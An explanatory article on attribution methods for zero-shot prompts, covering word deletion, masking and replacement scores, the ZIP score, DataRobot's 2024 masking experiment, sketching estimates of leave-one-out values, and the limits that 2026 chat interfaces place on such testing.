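# Measuring which words in a zero-shot instruction a language model depends on

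## What a zero-shot instruction is and what it means to remove a word from it

A zero-shot instruction tells a language model how to do a task without giving it worked examples. The best-known one is "Let's think step by step", which researchers in 2022 put after arithmetic problems so that a model would write out its working before it answered. Since then, several groups have tried to measure how much each word of such an instruction matters. They delete the word, blank it out or replace it with another, send the altered instruction to the model, and compare the new output with the original. The resulting number is the word's removal score. Computing it only requires sending text and reading replies, so the method works on black-box models, whose inner workings outsiders cannot access.

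### Prompts, words and tokens

A language model is a program that estimates which text is likely to follow the text it receives, called the prompt. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), like most recent work, uses "prompt" for the entire string that goes into the model. The 2020 paper on GPT-3 used the word more narrowly. In "Translate English to French: llama", it called only "llama" the prompt and the rest a "task description".

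Schulhoff and colleagues call the part of a prompt that states the task the "directive" and the worked examples "exemplars". A zero-shot prompt has a directive and no exemplars, a one-shot prompt has one exemplar, and a few-shot prompt has several. The few-shot tests of GPT-3 used between 10 and 100 exemplars, according to *Evaluation is all you need* (2024), a primer on prompting for social scientists. In most experiments the instruction stays fixed while the question changes, so a word's score is an average over many questions.

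In a chat service, the instruction often sits in a system prompt, which a developer writes once and the service places before every user's message. *Word Importance Explains How Prompts Affect Language Model Outputs* (Hackmann, Mahmoudian and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Answer concisely and always suggest using Python". OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning best practices* calls these prompts "developer messages" for its newer models.

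Models read and write tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Researchers usually assign removal scores to whole words, so they must define a word. Gohari Sadr, Madhusudan and Emami (2025), in *Think or Step-by-Step?*, split words at spaces. They write the well-known instruction "Let's think step-by-step" with hyphens, so it has three words. Without hyphens it has five, and deleting the first "step" leaves "Let's think by step".

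To reply, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole reply *r*, made of tokens *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, given a prompt *p*, is therefore a product:

$$P(r \mid p) = P(r_1 \mid p) \times P(r_2 \mid p, r_1) \times \dots \times P(r_n \mid p, r_1, \dots, r_{n-1})$$

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) treats a reply as one sample from this distribution. The logarithm of the product is the reply's log-probability, which only some interfaces report. Under greedy decoding, the model always picks the most likely token. Otherwise it draws a token at random, and a setting called temperature controls how often it draws one other than the most likely. Replies can then differ even when the whole prompt, including the instruction, stays the same.

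### Why people ask which words matter

In 2022 Kojima, Gu and colleagues, in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, compared 16 wordings on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems that take several steps. The model was OpenAI's text-davinci-002. Each wording stood at the start of the model's answer, and the model continued from there. A second prompt, ending "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", then drew out the number. Some of the results:

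| Text at the start of the answer | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7 |
| First, | 77.3 |
| Let's think like a detective step by step. | 70.3 |
| Let's think | 57.5 |
| Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer. | 18.7 |
| No added text | 17.7 |
| Abrakadabra! | 15.5 |

Dropping "step by step" lowered the score by 21.2 points. But "First," did almost as well as the best-scoring sentence and shares no word with it, so none of that sentence's words was necessary for the gain. Adding "like a detective" lowered the score by 8.4 points, although every original word was still there. The comparison was between whole wordings, and only "Let's think" is a plain deletion from the full sentence. It removes three words and the full stop together, leaving an unfinished sentence for the model to complete.

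These accuracies come from older models. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked newer models 198 PhD-level science questions, 25 times each. "Think step by step" raised the average scores of two reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, by about 3% compared with asking for a direct answer, but lowered the score of a third, Gemini Flash 2.5, by 3.3%. In its guide, OpenAI calls the phrase unnecessary for reasoning models, which already work through a problem before answering.

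Even with that feature switched off, models often reason in writing unprompted, so much of what the 2022 sentence once triggered now happens without it. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship model, on competition mathematics with the feature off. The sentence improved accuracy by 2.7 points over a request for the answer alone, and by 16.0 points over answers that the researchers began for the model and cut off after 16 tokens, which left no room for working.

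Other instructions still have large effects. Ariel and colleagues tested 29 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on grade-school mathematics. Nearly every reply ran past 16 tokens when the prompt had no instruction about showing working, compared with about a third when the prompt included an instruction not to show it.

The evidence on quality and accuracy is more mixed. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite 12,000 instructions ten times each, with paraphrases, irrelevant background, changes of tone, vaguer phrasing or typing errors. A second model answered all 132,000 versions, including the originals, and a third graded the replies. Grades varied across versions of the same instruction, but less when the average grade was high. Each version apparently got only one reply, so some of this variation may have occurred even with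 identical wording. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that frontier models scored 97–99% on the LSAT, the American law school admission test, whether they got no added prompt, an expert persona or a prescribed format. Accuracy this close to the maximum leaves almost no room for a word to show an effect, even if the word changes the rest of the reply.

### Erasing words from a classifier

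Researchers were removing words from models' inputs before chat models existed. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) did this with classifiers, networks that read a text and choose a label from a fixed list. Their classifiers read sentences from film reviews and chose a label ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive. For a given word, the researchers took the test sentences that contained it and measured the probability the network gave to the correct label before and after they erased the word.

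Let *S*(*e*, *c*) be minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct label *c* for sentence *e*, so that a small *S* means the network is confident and right. Let *S*(*e*, *c*, ¬*w*) be the same quantity after erasing the word *w*. Over a set *E* of sentences, the word's importance is the average relative change:

$$I(w) = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{e \in E} \frac{S(e,c,\neg w) - S(e,c)}{S(e,c)}$$

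(The paper prints the two terms in the numerator in the opposite order, but its reported scores are positive for helpful words, which fits the order given here.) If erasing a word lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.8 to 0.4, *S* rises from 0.22 to 0.92 and the score is about 3.1. Dividing by *S* inflates the score when the original probability is close to 1, so a fall from 0.99 to 0.5 scores about 68. That may be why "masterpiece" reached 104 in one network.

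Most of the top-scoring words were plainly evaluative, such as "dreadful" and "flawless". The same word could score very differently across the three networks that Li and colleagues trained. "Greatest" scored 9.5 in the most accurate network and 0.7 in the least accurate, so a removal score applies only to a word in a particular model. Scores could also be negative. One review called a film flat "but with a revelatory performance", and erasing "revelatory" helped the network classify the review as negative.

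Removal is easier to score in a classifier, because it has a short list of possible outputs and a known correct one, and the researchers could read these networks' probabilities directly. A chat model writes open-ended text that may vary from run to run, and its interface may hide the probabilities. Scoring the removal of a word from an instruction therefore requires more decisions beforehand about what to measure and how.

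### The three choices in every removal method

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) found in *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* that 26 methods, many of them built for images or tables of data, all measure what happens when a model loses part of its input. Three choices define each method: how to remove the part, which behaviour of the model to measure, and how to summarise the results. A longer version of the work, *Explaining by Removing* (2020), adds that the options for each choice can be combined freely, and that a method is incomplete until someone has made all three choices. The importance of a word such as "think" in an instruction is therefore undefined until then.

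A tester can remove "step-by-step" from "Let's think step-by-step" by deletion, masking or replacement. Deletion leaves "Let's think". Masking puts a blank where the word stood, as in "Let's think _", which is the method Hackmann and colleagues use. Replacement puts in another word, as in "Let's think gradually". Most models that Covert and colleagues discuss cannot run with an input missing, so the tester has to fill the gap, for instance with a zero or a grey patch. A language model accepts text of any length, so the tester can delete a word without filling the gap, but the shortened prompt is still a complete instruction with a meaning of its own.

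Covert and colleagues also strictly require that the result after removal not depend on what the removed part was. Deletion and masking meet this condition, but replacing a word with a synonym does not, because the tester chose the synonym for its similarity to the original word. They make the same objection to blurring part of an image, since a blurred mountain is still recognizable as a mountain.

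The next choice is the outcome measure, the quantity to compare before and after removing the word. Gohari Sadr and colleagues use a small problem as an example, in which Alice has 5 apples, gives 2 to Bob and 1 to Charlie, and the model has to say how many are left. With the full instruction, the reply goes through three numbered steps and arrives at 2. Suppose that without "step-by-step" the model replies only "2". Removing the word then leaves the final answer unchanged but eliminates nearly all of the reply's length. Hackmann and colleagues measure length, readability and closeness to a topic, and a word can greatly affect one of these and hardly affect another.

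A tester can compare the model's final answer after a word is deleted with the correct answer, which gives a change in accuracy, or with the model's answer to the full instruction, which gives a flip rate. If deleting "think" turns 10 right answers in 100 into wrong ones and 10 wrong answers into right ones, accuracy stays the same, but the flip rate is at least 20%.

Where log-probabilities are available, a tester can instead keep the original reply fixed and compute how probable it is under the altered prompt. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) uses this measure to score steps in the action histories of AI agents. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) points out that this probability can fall even when the meaning of the reply stays the same, because the altered prompt may lead the model to express the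 same idea in other words.

The tester must still choose how to summarize each word's effect. A tester can remove one word at a time from the full instruction or add one word at a time to an empty one, and the two methods can give different results. Kojima's figures roughly illustrate the difference. Removing "step by step" from the full sentence lowered accuracy by 21.2 points, and adding "Let's think" to an empty slot raised it by 39.8. These figures don't show which half matters more, because one starts from the full sentence and the other from nothing. A fair comparison would also need the accuracy of "Step by step." alone, which Kojima and colleagues did not report.

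A three-word instruction has eight versions, counting the full one and the empty one. Deleting one word at a time uses four of them, the full instruction and the three versions missing one word, while the Shapley value, a summary from game theory, averages over all eight. A summary can also name a set of words without scoring each one. For example, Li and colleagues searched for the fewest words whose erasure would change a classifier's decision.

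The two main alternatives to removing words both require access to the model's internal values. Gradient methods compute how the output would change if the numbers representing a word changed slightly, and attention methods read the weights the model uses to combine information from different words. Outsiders cannot use either method on closed models because the companies that run those models do not release these values.

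### Where researchers part ways

The simplest view is that deleting a word and comparing the outputs shows how much the model depends on that word. Gohari Sadr and colleagues argue for replacing words as well as deleting them, and their ZIP score averages over both kinds of change. A third view is that words act together, so scoring one word at a time can miss the effect of a combination.

These views differ on three questions. Is the change in output larger than the variation between two replies to the same prompt? Does the change come from losing the word, or from the damaged sentence that the deletion leaves? Does a high score show what the model uses when it processes the intact instruction, or only that removing the word changes the output?

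## The view that deleting a word shows how much the model depends on it

The simplest way to find out whether a word matters is to delete it and see whether the model's replies change. If they do, the model depended on the word counterfactually, meaning that the output would have been different without it. On this view, the leave-one-out score, which compares the full instruction with a copy missing one word, is enough to show whether the model depends on that word.

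### The case for deletion

A deletion test removes a word from the prompt and records what the model then does. Some methods for ranking words don't check the model's response. *VISTA* (Ahmed, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2026) represents each word by 50 numbers from GloVe, an older collection of word vectors. It adds up the vectors of all the words in a prompt, subtracts one word's vector and measures how far the total moves. In the paper's example, "AI" scores 10.60 in "The AI system processes natural language effectively", and "The" scores 0.0018. These scores come only from the word vectors, so they would be the same for every chat model and can't show which words a particular one depends on. A sum also ignores word order, so shuffling the sentence wouldn't change the scores.

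Hackmann and colleagues point out that a word can have high attention without affecting the reading level or topic of the reply, even though attention weights come from the model itself. When testers delete a word instead, they choose which property of the reply to study and measure it directly.

Deletion also needs no second model. Replacing a word requires a list of substitutes, often made with the help of another language model, and different lists can give different scores. Two testers who delete the same word get the same shortened instruction, provided they agree on how to split the instruction into words.

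Deleting a word also tests a change that instruction writers consider making. A developer deciding whether to remove "carefully" from a system prompt wants to know what the replies would be like without it. If the word is useless, keeping it adds a little to the cost of every message. Deletion can leave an unnatural sentence, but that objection matters less here if the developer would send the shortened sentence.

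Researchers still use the leave-one-out score as a reference. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* includes it as one of two baselines for a benchmark of more than 1,300 annotated records of AI agents at work. That baseline deletes a whole component, such as a user message or a tool's output. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, treat the leave-one-out values as correct and look for a way to estimate them with less computation.

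A score of zero means that deleting only that word made no measurable difference on the questions tested. It doesn't prove that the model ignored the word, since another word may carry the same information.

### Three leave-one-out scores

Let *s* be an instruction of *n* words and *s*₋ᵢ the same instruction without its *i*-th word. The tester has *M* questions, *q*₁ to *q*ₘ, and collects *K* replies to each question under each version of the instruction. In the formulas below, the version without the word comes second, so a positive score means the word raises the quantity.

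**Log-probability of a fixed reply.** The tester saves one reply *r*ⱼ to each question under the full instruction, then computes how probable that same reply is with and without the word:

$$D_i = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \left[ \log P(r_j \mid s, q_j) - \log P(r_j \mid s_{-i}, q_j) \right]$$

Suppose a reply has a log-probability of −12 under the full instruction and −15 without the word. The difference is 3, so the word made this reply about 20 times as probable (*e*³ ≈ 20). Liaw and colleagues define a token's importance using only the log-probability without the token. This gives the same ranking as the difference, because the log-probability under the full instruction is the same whichever token is deleted.

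This measure does not require repeated sampling from the altered version, because the probability of a given text under a given prompt is a single number. If the model drew the saved replies at random from its own distribution, the average score over many replies approaches the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. This divergence is never negative, so the score measures how strongly the word shifts the replies but not whether it makes them longer, shorter, better or worse.

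**Flip rate.** Let *a*ₖ(*s*, *q*) be the final answer in the *k*-th reply to question *q* under instruction *s*. The flip rate is the share of comparisons in which the two answers differ:

$$F_i = \frac{1}{MK} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}\left[ a_k(s, q_j) \neq a_k(s_{-i}, q_j) \right]$$

The symbol **1** equals 1 when the answers differ and 0 when they match. The flip rate suits questions with short, definite answers. It doesn't show whether the word helps or hurts either, so a tester who wants to know that must also compute the change in accuracy.

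**A text score.** Let *y*ₖ(*s*, *q*) be the whole *k*-th reply and *f* any function that turns a text into a number, such as its length in words:

$$T_i = \frac{1}{MK} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[ f(y_k(s, q_j)) - f(y_k(s_{-i}, q_j)) \right]$$

If *f* is the length of a reply in words and *T*ᵢ is 40, the word makes replies 40 words longer on average. If *f* is 1 for a correct reply and 0 for a wrong one, *T*ᵢ is the change in accuracy.

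### What is lost without the sign

Some methods, including that of Hackmann and colleagues, take the absolute value of each difference before averaging. A word that lengthens replies by 40 words and a word that shortens them by 40 then get the same score. A developer who wants shorter replies would keep one and cut the other, but can't tell from the score which one to keep.

The result also depends on whether the absolute value is taken before or after averaging. Suppose that deleting a word makes half of the replies 10 words shorter and the other half 14 words longer. The signed average is a gain of 2 words, but the average of the absolute differences is 12. The larger number could reflect a real effect that depends on the question, which the signed average would hide. It could also come from random variation between replies, which does not cancel out when the differences are made absolute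 first.

Absolute differences also depend on an arbitrary choice of pairs. Say the model gives replies of 50 and 70 words with the full instruction, and of 70 and 50 words with the word deleted. Pairing them in that order gives an average absolute difference of 20 words, but reversing the order of the second set gives zero. The signed average is zero either way, because it's the difference between two means. Testers can avoid these problems by saving every reply's score with its sign and reporting the signed average first.

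### The procedure in a chat interface

The following steps produce a flip rate and a text score for each word. They require only the ability to send prompts and read replies.

1. Split the instruction into words and number them by position. Position matters because a word can occur twice, as "answer" does in "You answer like Al Gore. Give a detailed answer." Decide in advance what happens to punctuation.
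2. Choose the questions, and use the same ones for every version of the instruction. If accuracy is an outcome measure, each question needs a known correct answer.
3. Fix the model version and all settings.
4. Send the full instruction with each question, *K* times, starting a new conversation each time so that earlier replies can't influence later ones. These replies are the baseline.
5. Delete the first word, close the gap it leaves, and send the shortened instruction with every question, again *K* times. Put the word back, delete the second word, and continue to the end.
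6. Extract the final answer from every reply by the same rule. A request for a set answer format can help, but it should stay outside the instruction under test. Count refusals and cut-off replies separately, because a missing answer isn't a changed answer.
7. Compute the outcome measures and average them over questions and replies.

The next table uses the four-word instruction "Explain your answer briefly" as an example, with ten questions and one reply per question. All the numbers are invented.

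| Instruction sent | Mean length (words) | Length score | Correct answers | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain your answer briefly | 60 | – | 8 of 10 | – |
| your answer briefly | 20 | +40 | 7 of 10 | 30% |
| Explain answer briefly | 62 | −2 | 8 of 10 | 0% |
| Explain your briefly | 65 | −5 | 8 of 10 | 20% |
| Explain your answer | 100 | −40 | 9 of 10 | 10% |

Deleting "explain" and deleting "briefly" change the length by equal amounts in opposite directions. The flip rate gives a different order, with "answer" above "briefly". Deleting "answer" left accuracy at 8 out of 10 because one right answer became wrong and one wrong answer became right. "Explain your briefly" is also ungrammatical, so the 20% flip rate may be due as much to the broken grammar as to the missing noun.

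Ten questions are too few for a real test, since one changed answer moves the flip rate by ten percentage points. With 150 questions and five replies each, one change moves it by about 0.13 points.

The number of calls is the number of versions, times the number of questions, times the number of replies:

$$\text{calls} = (n + 1) \times M \times K$$

The extra 1 is for the full instruction. The invented example takes 5 × 10 × 1 = 50 calls. A ten-word instruction with 150 questions and five replies takes 11 × 150 × 5 = 8,250 calls. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If each call used 100 input tokens and 500 output tokens, the test would cost about $172 on Claude Fable 5.2 and half as much on Claude Opus 5.5.

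Long system prompts take more computation to test because each additional word adds another version. Hackmann and colleagues suggest skipping very common words such as "the" and removing whole sections first, then paragraphs within the sections that matter, then sentences and words. For a 1,000-word prompt with ten equal sections, testing every word needs 1,001 versions, while testing the ten sections and then every word of the most important one needs 111. This shortcut can miss influential words if a section contains two whose effects cancel, because the tester would then skip that section.

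### A test from 2024

Hackmann and colleagues at the software company DataRobot published an early version of this procedure for chat models in March 2024. The experiment, now mainly of historical interest, used GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama2-13B, which are several generations old and both let the researchers set the temperature.

Hackmann and colleagues adapted permutation importance, a technique for models that use tables of data. An analyst scrambles one column, such as customers' ages, and checks how much worse the model's predictions become. Instead of scrambling columns, Hackmann and colleagues masked words in a system prompt with underscores, so that "Answer concisely and always suggest using Python" became "_ concisely and always suggest using Python". Underscores are unusual in instructions, so the resulting scores may differ from those that plain deletion would give.

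They define the importance of word *k* as

$$w(k) = \frac{1}{NM} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \left| f(m(s, u_j)) - f(m(s_k, u_j)) \right|$$

Here *s* is the system prompt, *s*ₖ the prompt with word *k* masked, *u*ⱼ a user's question, *m* the model's reply and *f* a text score. *N* is the number of replies, which the researchers set to 3, at a temperature of 1. They suggest one reply for speed and five for more reliable scores. *M* is the number of questions. The experiment used only one question per system prompt, so a score could reflect how the word interacts with that particular question. The researchers acknowledge that the choice of question changes the scores.

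They used three text scores:

- Word count.
- Flesch reading ease, a readability formula based on the length of sentences and words.
- Topic similarity. A separate program converts the reply and the name of a topic, such as "AI", into vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them.

GPT-4 wrote seven paragraphs on each of five topics, which were used to choose among three programs for measuring topic similarity. The small model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 separated matching from non-matching topics most clearly, and a multilingual model largely failed.

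Any such method is hard to test because nobody knows the true importance of each word. To address this, Hackmann and colleagues added a short suffix with an obvious purpose to many system prompts. For one dataset, GPT-4 wrote the prompts and questions from a list of 112 topics. A typical prompt was "You are a nurse". For the other, they took human-written questions from SQuAD 2, a reading-comprehension dataset, and used the system prompt "Answer truthfully."

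| Dataset | Suffix | Text score it should affect |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-4 | Give a detailed answer | Word count |
| Written by GPT-4 | Prefer technical terms | Reading ease |
| Written by GPT-4 | Focus on how [COMPANY] could help | Similarity to the company's name |
| SQuAD 2 | Respond in the form of a long story | Word count |
| SQuAD 2 | Explain the answer like I am five | Reading ease |
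| SQuAD 2 | Describe if there are any relationships to AI research | Similarity to "AI" |

For each prompt, the researchers measured the effect of adding the whole suffix and the highest importance score of any single word in it. If the method works, prompts on which the suffix has a large effect should also have a high-scoring word in the suffix. The two measures correlated positively for every combination of dataset, model, suffix and text score. The trend was the same for Llama2-13B as for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the researchers had too few Llama2-13B results to be sure that the method works as well on that model.

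The highest word score was usually larger than the effect of the whole suffix. Hackmann and colleagues expected this, because one word can raise a score while another lowers it, leaving the suffix with little total effect. Their formula discards the signs of the effects, which would show whether this happened. Chance is another possible explanation, since the largest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. The "long story" suffix was an exception on GPT-3.5 Turbo, where its total effect was usually larger than its highest word score.

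The correlations are reasonable evidence that masking single words detects something real about a suffix, but weaker evidence that it identifies the right word. The test uses only the highest score, so the result would be the same if "a" had received that score instead of "detailed" in "Give a detailed answer". Some of the correlation could also arise even if the method failed to identify the right words. If a system prompt leads to long replies whose length varies a lot, both the suffix effect and the word scores will tend to be large.

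### What chat interfaces allow in 2026

Anyone repeating the experiment today has fewer of the options described above, because the interfaces of many recent models hide log-probabilities, fix the temperature or hide the model's reasoning.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities unless "reasoning effort", which controls how much the model works through a problem before replying, is set to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer "none", but GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do. A tester can therefore apparently get log-probabilities from those three, but only with reasoning switched off. A word's score in that mode may not hold for the same model when it reasons.

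Google's interfaces have also become more restrictive. On the company's developer forum, J_Kvt reports in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that neither model returned log-probabilities, although Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. Another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, quotes an error message rejecting a request for log-probabilities from Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, though the same request had worked before. *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* reports that Google's newer Interactions interface has no field for requesting them.

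Without log-probabilities, a tester can't compute *D*ᵢ, the score based on a fixed reply, and has to sample replies and compare them. An interface that reports log-probabilities may do so only for text the model has just written and a few likely alternatives at each position. A tester can still use these for a multiple-choice test, where the answer is a single letter, by reading how probable "B" was before and after the deletion. But they aren't enough to score a saved paragraph, because the model may write a different one after the word is deleted.

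OpenAI requires developers to leave out temperature, like log-probabilities, unless reasoning effort is "none". A developer reports in *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that several reasoning models do accept a temperature at that setting. Anthropic tells users of Claude Fable 5.2 to omit temperature, as well as top-p and top-k, which restrict the tokens the model can draw from. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the temperature for that previous version must be 1.0 or unset. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, doesn't let users change the temperature of its Kimi K2.6 model either.

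Kimi K2.6 has a fixed temperature of 1, which rules out greedy decoding. With greedy decoding, one reply per question might be enough, and the ten-word test would need 11 × 150 = 1,650 calls. At a temperature of 1, replies vary between calls, so the tester needs several for each question. The model also returns only one reply per request, so five replies take five requests.

Users can't turn off reasoning in Claude Fable 5.2, and the model determines when and how much to reason. The interface can hide the reasoning or summarize it, so a tester can measure how deleting "step by step" from an instruction changes the final reply but can't compare the full reasoning before and after the deletion. Comparing the lengths of the summaries wouldn't help, because long reasoning can have a short summary.

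Hidden reasoning can also distort the results because it counts towards the maximum length that a user sets for a reply. If the limit is low, Claude Fable 5.2 can use it all up on reasoning and return no text. A tester who mistakes these blank replies for changed answers would overestimate the flip rate.

An instruction about reasoning may work on one version of a model and fail on the next. Anthropic reports that a line such as "answer directly without deliberating" usually worked on Claude Fable 5.1 but, in its tests, didn't stop Claude Fable 5.2 from reasoning at medium effort or above. The words in that line would therefore need to be scored again on each version, at the same effort level. That level would have to be set explicitly, because the default is "high" on Claude Fable 5.2 and "medium" on Claude Opus 5.5.

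Claude Fable 5.2 also does not accept prefilled replies, in which a user writes the first words of the model's answer. Kojima and colleagues tested "Let's think step by step" in that position, so nobody can repeat their exact setup on this model.

Long conversations are harder to test than single questions. Suppose a developer has a saved 20-turn conversation and wants to know how the last reply would change if the system prompt had lacked one word. Claude Fable 5.2 ties its earlier reasoning to the text that came before it, so the interface returns an error if the developer edits the system prompt and sends that reasoning back. A setting lets the request go through with the affected reasoning removed, but then the test changes both the word and the model's record of its own reasoning. The clean alternative is to rerun the whole conversation with the shortened prompt.

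A tester should also leave off the optional feature in Anthropic's interface that passes a request to an older model, such as Claude Opus 5, after Claude Fable 5.2 declines it. With the feature on, some replies would come from a different model, and the resulting differences could be mistaken for the effect of deleting a word.

### Estimating the scores with fewer evaluations

Testing every word separately becomes slow when the prompt is a collection of documents with tens of thousands of tokens. In November 2026, Liaw and colleagues proved that, for models with a property called stability, the number of evaluations needed for a given accuracy doesn't depend on the length of the prompt. Their method uses calculus, so it needs a way to delete a token gradually.

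They give each token *i* a weight *w*ᵢ between 0 and 1, where 0 keeps the token and 1 deletes it. At 0.3, the token's share in the model's attention calculation is multiplied by 0.7. Let *φ*(*w*) be the log-probability of a fixed reply for a given set of weights, *φ*(0) its value for the full prompt and *φ*(*e*ᵢ) its value with only token *i* deleted. A Taylor expansion, which predicts a function's value from its derivatives at a single point, connects the two:

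$$\phi(e_i) = \phi(0) + \frac{\partial \phi}{\partial w_i} + \frac{1}{2} \frac{\partial^2 \phi}{\partial w_i^2} + \dots$$

Backpropagation, the standard technique for computing gradients in neural networks, gives the first derivative for all the tokens in one pass. Ordinary gradient methods use only this derivative, so they can underestimate the effect of a deletion when *φ* doesn't change linearly as the weight goes from 0 to 1. Calculating all the higher derivatives would take far too much computation. Liaw and colleagues instead measure how the gradient changes along random directions and combine these measurements to estimate the higher terms for every token. They then compute the exact effect of deletion for the few tokens whose estimates look least reliable.

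Stability is the assumption that the higher terms shrink quickly. If *T*⁽ʳ⁾ is the array of all the coefficients of order *r* in the expansion, the function is stable when, for every *B* > 0 and every *r* ≥ 1,

$$\left\| T^{(r)} \right\|_F \le \frac{\alpha(B)}{B^r}$$

The left side is the overall size of the array, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The function *α*(*B*) sets the scale and, in the case that interests the researchers, doesn't grow with the prompt's length. With *B* = 4, the upper limit falls by a factor of four at each order, so the algorithm can ignore all but the first few orders.

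For a stable function, the algorithm estimates all *n* leave-one-out values to within an error proportional to *ε*, with 99% probability, using a number of evaluations of the order of

$$\min\left\{ n, \; \frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon} \right\}$$

An adaptation of an earlier method by Sam Gunn, who introduced stability for a related problem, would need a number of evaluations proportional to log(*n*)/*ε*². Liaw and colleagues also proved that no algorithm with the same kind of access can improve on their formula by more than a constant factor. Their proof uses functions of the form *φ*(*w*) = *w*ᵀ*Aw*, where *A* is a random symmetric matrix. For these functions, the leave-one-out values are the matrix's diagonal entries, and each evaluation gives too little information about the matrix to determine them all with few evaluations.

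The constant factor is large. With *ε* = 1/16 and a 1% chance of failure, the settings in the proof require about 19,500 evaluations, so the guarantee saves nothing on a prompt with fewer tokens than that. Constants in such proofs are often much larger than necessary, and the researchers used far fewer evaluations in their experiment. They gave Llama-3.2-1B, a small open-weight model, a prompt with 12 short passages, of which only the seventh contained the answer to the question. They deleted whole passages, tested the seventh one exactly and estimated the others from eight random directions at a time.

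Over 128 repetitions, the estimates varied less than the older method's did with the same number of directions. The estimated coefficients shrank over the first four orders, as stability requires. Liaw and colleagues call the experiment "extremely minimal" and note that deleting each of the 12 passages in turn may have been faster. The stability of large current models on long prompts remains to be tested.

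Someone who can only use a closed chat interface cannot run this algorithm, because it has to set a token's weight to values between 0 and 1, and even to complex numbers, and read gradients from inside the model. The interface only lets them include or omit a word and read the text it returns. The lower limit on the number of evaluations still applies to them, because they learn less from each call than the proof allows.

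The two kinds of deletion also differ slightly. Liaw and colleagues remove a token from the attention calculation but leave the other tokens at their original positions, while deleting a word from the text shifts every later token to an earlier position.

The method of Liaw and colleagues could save little computation on a ten-word instruction. It would reduce only the 11 in 11 × 150 × 5. The other two factors multiply the number of runs by 750, and they are needed because questions differ and replies to the same question vary.

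## The view that words should be replaced as well as deleted

Deleting a word shows what a model does without it, but not whether another word would have worked equally well. For example, a developer whose system prompt says "Explain your answer briefly" may want to know whether "concisely" would produce the same replies. Gohari Sadr and colleagues therefore replace each word with several others as well as deleting it, and average the results into one score.

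### The case for replacement

A word can matter for its exact meaning as well as its presence. "Let's think step-by-step" and "Let's guess step-by-step" have the same length and grammar but different meanings, so if a model answers differently under the two instructions, the difference comes from the choice of verb. Deleting "think" leaves "Let's step-by-step", which tests the effect of having no verb in that place.

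A fluent substitute also keeps the sentence grammatical. Deleting "answer" from "Explain your answer briefly" breaks the grammar, but replacing it with "reasoning" leaves an instruction that a developer might send. If the replies then change, the tester can rule out broken grammar as the cause.

Replacing a word, unlike deleting it, adds the substitute's own meaning to the instruction. When "guess" replaces "think", the change in the replies reflects both the loss of "think" and the addition of "guess". Averaging over several substitutes for each word reduces this problem, because the peculiarities of any one substitute then have less effect on the result.

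### How the ZIP score works

ZIP stands for "Zero-shot Importance of Perturbation", where a perturbation is a small change to the input. Gohari Sadr and colleagues explain the method using the word "breath" in "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step".

GPT-4 first generates synonyms as substitutes for a word, along with related words from the same area of meaning that aren't synonyms. For "breath", a synonym might be "inhalation" and a related word might be "sigh". The researchers also create a variant with the word deleted. Each variant changes only the word under test.

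A similarity filter then keeps only the variants close in meaning to the original instruction, and a grammar filter removes those that are no longer proper sentences. About nine variants per word remain. The model answers the same questions under the original instruction and under each variant, and a disagreement function compares each pair of replies.

For questions with a definite answer, the function is 1 if the two final answers differ and 0 if they match. For translations, it has to depend on how similar the two texts are, because two good translations of a sentence rarely match word for word.

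Let *s* be the instruction, *s*ᵢᵥ the version with the *v*-th change to word *i*, and *V*ᵢ the number of variants for that word. With *M* questions, *y*(*s*, *q*) for the model's output and *d* for the disagreement function, the score is an average over variants and questions:

$$\text{ZIP}_i = \frac{1}{V_i M} \sum_{v=1}^{V_i} \sum_{j=1}^{M} d\left( y(s, q_j),\; y(s_{iv}, q_j) \right)$$

For definite answers, this is the flip rate averaged over all the changes to one word. The following table shows the calculation for "breath" with ten questions, using invented substitutes and numbers.

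| Start of the instruction | Kind of change | Changed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Take a deep inhalation and work… | Synonym | 1 of 10 |
| Take a deep sigh and work… | Related word | 2 of 10 |
| Take a deep gasp and work… | Related word | 3 of 10 |
| Take a deep and work… | Deletion | 6 of 10 |

With all four variants, 12 of 40 answers changed, so the score is 30%. But the grammar filter removes the deletion "Take a deep and work" because it's ungrammatical. Without that variant, 6 of 30 answers changed, so the score drops to 20%.

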